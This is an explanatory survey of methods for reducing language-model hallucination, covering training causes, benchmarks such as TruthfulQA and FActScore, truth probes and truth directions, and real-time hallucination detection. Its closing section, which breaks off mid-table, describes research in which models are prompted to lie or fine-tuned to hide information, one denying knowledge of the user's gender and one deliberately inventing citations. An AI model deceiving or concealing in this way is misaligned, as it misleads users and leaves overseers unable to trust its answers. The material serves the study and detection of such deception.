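# Reducing hallucination by changing a language model's weights, activations or decoding

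## Why models state falsehoods and where one can intervene

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, one small piece at a time. Training on a large amount of text teaches it many facts and a fluent style, but it writes just as fluently when it lacks the relevant facts. When a model presents a false or unsupported factual statement as true, researchers call the statement a hallucination. One way to reduce hallucination is to give the model better material, such as search results. The other is to change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), or its decoding (the procedure that turns its predictions into words).

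"Hallucination" has had several meanings. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summarization, it came to cover any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. It later came to mean fluent text that is wrong about the world. The same output can be a hallucination in one sense but not in another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might count the reply as a hallucination, but someone testing general knowledge would not. Liu and colleagues propose first specifying a reference world, meaning the facts used to judge the output, and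 a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes "factuality hallucination", where output conflicts with world knowledge, from "faithfulness hallucination", where output departs from the prompt or a supplied document. A model that misreports a contract pasted into its prompt has made a faithfulness error, even if its claim happens to be true in the world. Methods that change a model's weights, activations or decoding mostly aim to improve factuality, using Wikipedia or a web search as the reference for what is true.

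Some researchers define hallucination more narrowly. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for text that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the Paris games, for the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. Under the narrow definition the answer is out of date but not a hallucination, while the broader definition counts it as one. The distinction matters in practice because adjusting activations cannot supply knowledge of an event that happened after training ended.

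Hallucination differs from both lying and ignorance. A liar says something they believe is false in order to mislead, while a model can hallucinate without that belief or aim. Ignorance doesn't have to lead to hallucination, because a model that lacks a fact can still abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model didn't know the birthday, but instead of abstaining it hallucinated, confidently giving three different wrong dates in three attempts.

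### One question through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Suppose a model is asked "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" (the cellist was born in Paris). It has written "Yo-Yo Ma was born in" and must now supply the next word.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight model used in many of the experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each token's position. Each layer computes something from the total and adds the result back.

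A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, 32 per layer in LLaMA-7B, and each head carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. At the final "in", one head might bring in something about "Yo-Yo Ma" and another something about "born". The second part, a multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the attention step like this:

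$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\,\mathrm{Att}_l^h\!\left(P_l^h x_l\right)$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$. The matrix $P$ maps it into the smaller space of head $h$, $\mathrm{Att}$ mixes in information from other tokens, and $Q$ maps the result back. The addition matters most for intervention. Because each head adds its own vector to the total, a researcher can change one head's contribution and leave the others in that layer alone.

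After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three tokens have any real chance, with invented logits of 5 for "Paris", 4 for "Beijing" and 3 for "Boston". These give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it answers "Paris". Sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it would name a wrong city about a third of the time. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, without checking the claim against an outside source.

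### Why training leaves falsehoods in

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token in real text. Its loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss does not depend on whether the text is true. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the consequence with the question of where Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss is very high whenever the training text contains any other reply. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and cities, including wrong ones, gets a much lower loss.

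As a hypothetical example, suppose the first model gives a probability of one in a million to the reply in the training text, "He was born in Paris". Its loss is $-\ln(10^{-6}) \approx 13.8$. Suppose the second model puts 5% on each of ten correct phrasings, including that one, and the remaining half on wrong cities. Its loss on the same reply is $-\ln(0.05) \approx 3.0$, although it gives a wrong answer half the time.

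The example proves slightly less than it seems to, because much of the first model's penalty comes from its odd wording. A third model that varied the wording but always named Paris would have a lower loss than either. So the loss does not favor falsehood as such when the text is true. The problem arises when the model has not learned the fact well enough to rule out the other cities. Spreading probability across all the cities then gives the lowest loss, and Tian and colleagues say the errors occur in just those cases.

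Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They prove that pretraining on error-free text would still produce errors, by tying generation to a simpler task: deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model gives a classifier for this task if one labels a statement valid whenever its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. The error rates then obey

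$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" for "is it valid"), $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays are the clean case. Each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and no pattern in the data lets a classifier work out a date it never saw. The classifier's error is therefore large, and the generation error has to be large too. In numbers, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The share of facts seen once serves as an estimate of the share never seen at all.

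The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it always answers "I don't know", but such a model fails to match the distribution of human text, which is the goal of pretraining. Later training could push a model toward abstention, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give more credit for guessing than for admitting ignorance. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning. It reports growing evidence that these models hallucinate more, but studies conflict over whether a complete training pipeline prevents this.

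Real training text also contains mistakes. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the training distribution, as a popular superstition is. They asked versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version gave the true but useless answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The largest version fit human writing more closely, which made its answer worse. Better learning should, however, fix arithmetic errors such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643).

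### Knowing and telling

A model that gives a false answer may still represent the right one internally. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether the statement the model has just processed is true. On TruthfulQA questions, Li and colleagues found a 40% difference between the accuracy of probes on LLaMA-7B and the accuracy of the model's own answers, which they describe as a gap between "knowing" and "telling". Their best single probe, on one attention head in the 14th layer, told true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

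The comparison favors the probe, though, because judging a finished answer is easier than composing one. *Inside-Out* (2025) instead compares two kinds of score on the same task, ranking candidate answers to a question. An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may use its intermediate computations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks the answers more accurately than any external one. The internal score measured more knowledge in all three models tested, by an average relative gap of 40% (the earlier 40% figure measures something different). In 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts. For those questions, drawing more samples and picking the best would be nearly useless.

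It is less clear how much "knowledge" this amounts to. An accurate probe shows that the model contains a readable signal correlated with truth. The model may not use that signal when it writes, and the signal may reflect something that merely accompanies truth in the data, such as the phrasing of the answers. Changing the activations and observing the effect on the output is a stronger test.

### Where to intervene

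In the example above, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 67%. Fine-tuning trains the model further, changing its weights so that the same question yields a higher logit for "Paris" from then on. The training data might be preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Steering leaves the weights as they are and adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, in the hope of moving them toward the true answer before the logits are computed. A decoding method changes how the program gets from logits to a token. The simplest example is switching from sampling to greedy choice, which removes the one-in-three error in this example. Greedy choice doesn't help when "Beijing" has the highest logit, so more ambitious decoding methods alter the logits before choosing a token.

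Inference means running a trained model, and "inference-time" methods take effect at that point. They may still need training data. Li and colleagues shift activations during inference, but they first fit probes to TruthfulQA answers labeled true or false, drawn from a pool of 5,918 question-answer pairs. Some other inference-time methods need no labels. Someone who only exchanges text with a company's hosted model cannot access its weights or activations, and so cannot use methods that change them.

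### TruthfulQA and its flaws

Many of the reported results for these methods come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, from health to conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions so that some people would answer them falsely because of a misconception. They tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it reliably got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them.

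In the generation task, the model writes an answer and a judge marks it for truth and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% for truth by always answering "No comment". The informativeness mark is there to catch this. In GPT-3's best result, 58% of answers were true but only 21% were both true and informative, compared with 94% and 87% for a human participant. Later papers often multiply the two scores together. In the multiple-choice task, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer. MC1 measures whether the single correct answer gets the highest probability, and MC2 measures the total share of probability that falls on the true answers.

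Both tasks have become less reliable over time. The original automatic judge was a fine-tuned GPT-3, and Bang and colleagues note that its base model is no longer available, so newer scores on the generation task depend on substitute judges. They also reviewed the MC1 errors of Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger open-weight model, and found that more than 200 answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. The probability a model gives a sentence reflects tone as well as content, so the model can favor a wrong option because the wording is closer to its own style. Some reference answers are also doubtful. For example, one says there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, which published studies dispute.

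A further problem is that one can often find the true answer without reading the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Several wrong options tend to be paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out is a good guess. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark creators' response, introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question. It found that nearly all models did better on the new version than on the old, which suggests that the extra options had not helped models much, and it judged past results likely valid. It also reported that the most capable models now tend to score highest, the reverse of the 2021 pattern.

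The repair was incomplete. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on half of the new pairs without the questions, and it picked the true answer in 83% of the other half. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reached 68.9% with a logistic regression on six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. According to their project page, the main reason is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about misconceptions, where the right reply is often "No". Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 pairs on which the same features do barely better than chance.

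None of this proves that ordinary models use the shortcut when someone asks them the questions. The risk is greater for a method that fits a probe or a steering direction to TruthfulQA's own answers. Such a probe can learn to detect answers that start with "No" instead of answers that are true. Testing it on held-out questions will not expose the mistake, because their answers follow the same pattern.

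### Scoring claim by claim

Short questions also miss most of what people ask models to write. A biography may contain thirty facts, some right and some wrong, and a single verdict on the whole is not much use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break an answer $y$ into a list $A_y$ of atomic claims, each a short sentence with one piece of information, and check every claim against a source $C$, in their case Wikipedia. The score of the answer is its factual precision, the share of claims that the source supports:

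$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The model's score is the average over the prompts it answers, excluding those on which it abstains. When human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer, which fits the argument about facts that training text seldom repeats. Claims late in a biography were also less accurate than early ones. Min and colleagues suggest that early errors lead to later ones, and that biographies tend to open with the best-documented facts. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, they built an automatic version that estimates a model's overall score with an error below 2%.

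They also warn that the score ignores recall, meaning how much of the relevant information an answer includes. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts, which presumably raised its score. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, try to close this loophole. Their metric, usually written VeriScore, extracts only claims that one could check, so that a line like "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" does not count against the model, and it looks for evidence through Google Search. If $S$ of an answer's $|C|$ extracted claims find support (here $C$ is the list of claims), precision is $P = S/|C|$ and recall is $R_K = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the median number of claims in answers to that kind of prompt. The final score combines them:

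$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

Three invented biographies of the same person, with $K = 10$, show what each measure rewards.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Factual precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cut to the safest facts | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Long | 30 | 20 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Cutting the ordinary biography to its three safest facts raises precision from 80% to 100%, but the reader loses five true facts and the model has learned nothing. This matters more when the score is also used in training. Tian and colleagues, for example, use FActScore to decide which of two answers a model should prefer. F1@K penalizes the cut, but it gives the long biography, which has ten unsupported claims, the same score as the ordinary one, which has two.

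"Unsupported" is also a weaker verdict than "false". When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. VeriScore counts both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims as unsupported. A low score can therefore mean that a model wrote falsehoods, or that it wrote about things that are hard to confirm with a web search.

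## Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier

Checking each claim against Wikipedia or a web search takes time and money, so researchers have looked for a cheaper signal of truth inside the model. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe, SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations"), that takes a model's activations at the end of a sentence and estimates whether the sentence is true. SAPLMA only detects falsehoods. It doesn't change the model's weights, activations or text, so another part of the system has to act on the result.

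They had a reason to expect such a signal, because whether a sentence is true affects what text is likely to follow it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that people once believed this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more often followed by text about the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well should therefore have some information about this difference in its activations.

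### How the classifier works

Azaria and Mitchell first built a dataset of 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made the statements for the first five from tables. For example, the hydrogen row gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a value from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the researchers dropped 48 facts that either checker questioned.

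Next they fed each statement to a model and recorded its activations. They used two open-weight models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, each with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. Nobody knew which layer's activations would best show whether a statement was true, so they trained a separate classifier on each of five layers (the 16th, 20th, 24th, 28th and last).

The classifier is a small feedforward network. It squeezes the 4,096 activations $a$ down to 256 numbers, then 128, then 64, and finally to one estimate of the probability that the statement is true:

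$$\hat{p} = \sigma\!\left(w^\top f_3(f_2(f_1(a))) + b\right), \qquad f_k(x) = \max(0,\, W_k x + b_k)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a result above 0.5 counts as "true". The whole network has about 1.1 million weights, compared with 6.7 billion in OPT, so running it alongside the model adds almost no computation.

Azaria and Mitchell's most important choice was to train each classifier on five topics and test it on the sixth. A classifier that had only learned which cities are in which countries would be no help with chemical elements.

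### Accuracy by layer and topic

The table gives the percentage of statements that each method classified correctly, where guessing gives about 50%.

| Method | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, layer 16 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 58 | 76 | 62 | 65 |
| OPT, layer 20 | 81 | 73 | 62 | 61 | 81 | 68 | 71 |
| OPT, layer 24 | 80 | 67 | 62 | 58 | 78 | 69 | 69 |
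| OPT, layer 28 | 77 | 58 | 59 | 58 | 72 | 66 | 65 |
| OPT, last layer | 78 | 57 | 58 | 60 | 69 | 65 | 64 |
| LLaMA2, layer 16 | 92 | 89 | 69 | 78 | 87 | 83 | 83 |
| LLaMA2, layer 20 | 88 | 85 | 70 | 78 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| LLaMA2, layer 24 | 87 | 78 | 68 | 74 | 71 | 79 | 76 |
| LLaMA2, layer 28 | 81 | 72 | 68 | 72 | 69 | 77 | 73 |
| LLaMA2, last layer | 76 | 67 | 68 | 73 | 67 | 74 | 71 |
| BERT | 54 | 55 | 56 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 54 |
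| OPT, 3 examples | 54 | 48 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 52 | 54 |
| OPT, 5 examples | 54 | 48 | 57 | 56 | 55 | 51 | 54 |

The classifier was most accurate on activations from the middle of LLaMA2 and from somewhat later in OPT. It was less accurate on the last layer, which Azaria and Mitchell had expected to be used mainly for choosing the next token. They suspect that accuracy differed between topics because the training data probably contains more text about cities and companies than about chemical elements and most animals.

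The same kind of classifier did barely better than guessing when trained on text vectors from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the statements was little help in telling whether they were true. In the few-shot baseline, the researchers showed OPT three or five labeled statements from the test topic and then asked about a new one, which also gave 54% accuracy on average. The comparison is a little unfair to prompting in general, because OPT was poor at answering such questions and never got past 52% without examples.

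As a further check, they shuffled the labels at random and trained the network again. Accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, so the network was too small to memorize the statements. With the correct labels, it must have found some regularity in the activations, though not necessarily truth.

The probability that a model gives a sentence is a poor substitute for the probe's score. OPT rated "The Earth is flat" thousands of times more likely than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence more often. SAPLMA gave them scores of 0.03 and 0.62 respectively. But rare words still affected SAPLMA, which gave the true sentence "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a score of 0.05 ("basketeer" is an unusual word for a basketball player).

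### Sentences the model wrote itself

To reduce hallucination, a detector has to work on the model's own sentences, which are messier than sentences built from tables. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT true statements, had it write the sentence after each one by greedy decoding, and removed any output that was not a factual claim. Three people checked the remaining 245 statements by searching the web and found 48.6% of them true.

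Classifiers trained on all six topics now scored between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, while the baselines stayed near 50%. The main problem was the cutoff, which led the classifiers to label about 70% of the statements true. Measured without a cutoff, the best layer had an AUC of 0.76. (AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers then used 30% of the statements to find a better cutoff, near 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Choosing this cutoff required labeled examples of the model's own writing, so the test is less strict than the one on held-out topics. GPT-4, given only the text of the same statements, judged 84.4% of them correctly.

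Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. All three checkers marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

### Why a model writes what its own activations mark as false

Azaria and Mitchell give three reasons why a model writes a sentence even when its activations reveal that the sentence is false. The first is that a model commits to one token at a time, while the probe judges the sentence only once it is complete. A sentence about Pluto may begin "Pluto is the smallest", because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but that opening is hard to finish truthfully. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 added "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is one of the two largest dwarf planets. Azaria and Mitchell suggest ending the sentence by saying that Pluto is the smallest body ever classified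 as a planet, but this is also false, because astronomers in the early 1800s counted the much smaller Ceres as a planet. Similarly, a model that has written "Tiztoutine has a population of" must produce a number, whether or not its training data contained one.

The second reason is that a true statement may have more possible wordings than a false one, so its probability is split among them. Suppose six correct completions have a probability of 10% each and one wrong completion has 15%. The correct completions add up to 60%, but the most likely completion is the wrong one. The third reason is that sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token that makes the sentence false.

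A check after each sentence could catch errors that word-by-word generation cannot avoid. Azaria and Mitchell propose that a system could mark a suspect sentence for the user, or delete it and write another, lowering the probability of the deleted words so that the same sentence does not come back. For borderline scores, they suggest showing a warning or requiring several classifiers to agree before a sentence counts as true. They did not test any of these proposals. They trained the classifier on isolated sentences, but in a longer answer the activations reflect earlier statements as well as the latest one. To correct for this, they suggest subtracting the activations recorded after the previous statement.

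### The objection from negated statements

A probe that detects truth should also work on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this by rebuilding the method on LLaMA-30b, a larger model with 60 layers. They reproduced the good results on held-out topics, then tried negated versions of the same statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over the three late layers they used.

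| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, with negations from the other topic in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Five of the six scores in the middle row are worse than guessing. The last row is more damaging, because those probes were trained on the affirmative form of every test statement and on several hundred negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

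They found a similar failure in contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to give the two confident and opposite answers, by minimizing

$$\left(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

A probe can reduce this loss to zero by outputting 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it, regardless of whether the sentences are true. The probes at two of the three layers did roughly this. At one layer, the average output was 0.99 for affirmative sentences and 0.01 for negated ones. Accuracy across all runs was between 50% and 57%.

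More varied training data would help with negation, but the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would be enough. Training requires statements that people can label with confidence, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims where a detector would be most useful. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online". A probe that has learned one of these properties will perform well on such statements but poorly on obscure or disputed claims.

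Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that the probe's output should be called the model's belief. An investor whose uncle is always wrong about stocks could make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice. The forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle, but they would not be what he believes. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. Probing tests only the first condition, while shifting the activations, as in inference-time intervention, bears on the second. They do not deny that models have beliefs. They argue that tracking truth could well help a model predict text, and that only experiments can settle whether it does.

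Someone who only wants fewer hallucinations can ignore the question about belief, because a reliable warning is useful whatever it measures, but they can't ignore the problem of coinciding properties as easily.

### Shared truth directions and their limits

Later researchers mostly used linear probes, which give each activation one weight. The list of weights is itself a vector, and moving the activations along it raises the score, so researchers call it a truth direction. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) answers the objection about negation with two directions in place of one. In simplified form, the activations for a statement are

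$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau \pi\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $\pi$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ marks truth in general, while $t_P$ reverses when the sentence contains a "not". A probe that trains only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two and learns their sum, $t_G + t_P$. A true negated statement sits at $t_G - t_P$, so its score is

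$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_P$ is the longer vector, the score is negative and the probe classifies true negations as false, which would explain accuracy below 50%. Training on both kinds of sentence makes it possible to isolate $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues report that, with this correction, accuracy is 94% on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

The balance between the two vectors depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on such sentences, but in layers 4 to 10 they got nearly every negated sentence backwards, with an AUC close to 0. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%.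 The two were level at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked. By the middle layers $t_G$ dominated, and the same simple probes handled negation well.

Layer choice does not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they used the last few layers of their model. They also used an older model and nonlinear probes, and took activations at the last word instead of the full stop, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

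Other failures remained at layer 25, where negation was no longer a problem. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on these statements. A probe trained on the five-city lists themselves reached 0.82, so the activations did contain a signal, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below an AUC of 0.65 on sums with three. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a sentence changed the direction. For simple facts, the old and new vectors were almost at right angles in some layers. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

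The position of the falsehood matters too. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but poorly when a little small talk followed it. Adding a fixed closing request to check the conversation for lies improved their performance greatly, which suggests that after the small talk, the last token didn't carry the information until the request made it relevant.

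Training the probe on more varied data is the most promising remedy so far. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, and its accuracy fell from 82% on that test to 54% on eight other datasets. The probe may have relied on the fact that true answers in TruthfulQA often begin with "No". When they trained on 41 datasets instead, accuracy on kinds of task not in the training data was about 70% for LLaMA2-7b-chat and 77% for Mistral-7b. Ten examples per dataset did almost as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. But asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 65% for LLaMA2-7b-chat and 73% for the 13-billion-parameter version, only a point below the best probe for that larger model.

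In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the shortcuts from the labels. They had a model answer a question, added the word "True" or "False" after its answer, and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. If the model's answer is that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Beijing, which is wrong, the probe should output 0 after "True" and 1 after "False". Correct and wrong answers are split evenly between the two outputs, so the length or style of an answer cannot help the probe predict the output. The probe has to combine the added word with whatever the activations contain about correctness.

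They trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For Gemma-2-2b, a conventional probe had an AUC of 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects; the new probe had 0.76 and 0.65. The new probe did better in five of six such transfers across three small models, but the two probes also used activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The new probes' AUCs on PopQA ranged from 0.57 to 0.68, which is still weak, and models hallucinate most about obscure subjects.

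### Detecting invented names and dates as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token of a long answer as the model produces it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text.

Models wrote long answers to thousands of questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each entity in the answers by searching the web for it. Any entity it could not support counted as hallucinated. The labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a test with planted errors, the procedure found 80.6% of the errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

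The simplest version of the probe is linear. It gives token $i$, with activations $h_i$, the score $p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because an error may affect only some of them, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. They improve detection but can change what the model writes unless training penalizes the change.

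On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87 and the LoRA version 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had 0.71 and takes far more compute. The probes did about as well on medical questions, which they had not been trained on. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long text, so many earlier results on trivia questions may not apply to long answers.

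With an AUC of 0.90, the best probe still makes many errors. If the cutoff allows false alarms on 10% of real entities, it catches about 70% of the invented ones. In an answer with 200 entities, 20 of them invented, it would flag 14 of the invented ones and 18 real names or dates. It can also miss false claims that connect real entities, such as one that credits a real prize to the wrong person.

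Obeso and colleagues also tried acting on a detection, which Azaria and Mitchell had only proposed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, their system stopped the model and answered "I don't know" as soon as any token's probe score passed a cutoff. Without this monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter cutoff raised the share of attempted answers that were right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Later researchers instead used probe scores as rewards to train the model itself.

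The probes also worked on text written by other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC. Someone with only API access to a model could therefore check its output by running the text through an open-weight model with a probe attached. The small loss also means that much of the signal a probe detects is present in the activations of a second model reading the same text, not only in those of the model that wrote it.

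### An honest error and a lie

Azaria and Mitchell put "lying" in their title, but their labels record only whether a statement is true, so their experiments did not require a model to lie. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens explicitly use "lie" to mean any falsehood. A stricter definition requires the model to believe that its statement is false. Under that definition, the wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday were honest errors, which a falsehood detector should flag but a lie detector should not.

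The two kinds of detector also fail in different cases. If training has taught a model a misconception, its activations may represent the misconception as true, and a probe that reads that representation will miss the error. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models reliably mislead without stating anything false, which leaves a truth probe with no falsehood to detect.

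*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, June 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the largest comparison of lie detectors. It tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The first was a separate model that judged the tested model's written reasoning and answer. The second, the Apollo probe, used the tested model's activations and was trained on data from Azaria and Mitchell's true and false facts. The third asked the model "did you lie?" and probed its activations as it replied. The fourth used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions and needed no activations.

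In the first test, instructions in the prompt led the models to give false answers to trivia questions that they otherwise answered correctly, which rules out most honest errors. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

For the second test, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One model treated every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating into French, but when asked, it denied having any information about the user's gender. Another invented citations in answers about AI safety. These could look just like ordinary hallucinations, but the model's written reasoning showed that it was making them up on purpose. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

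| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
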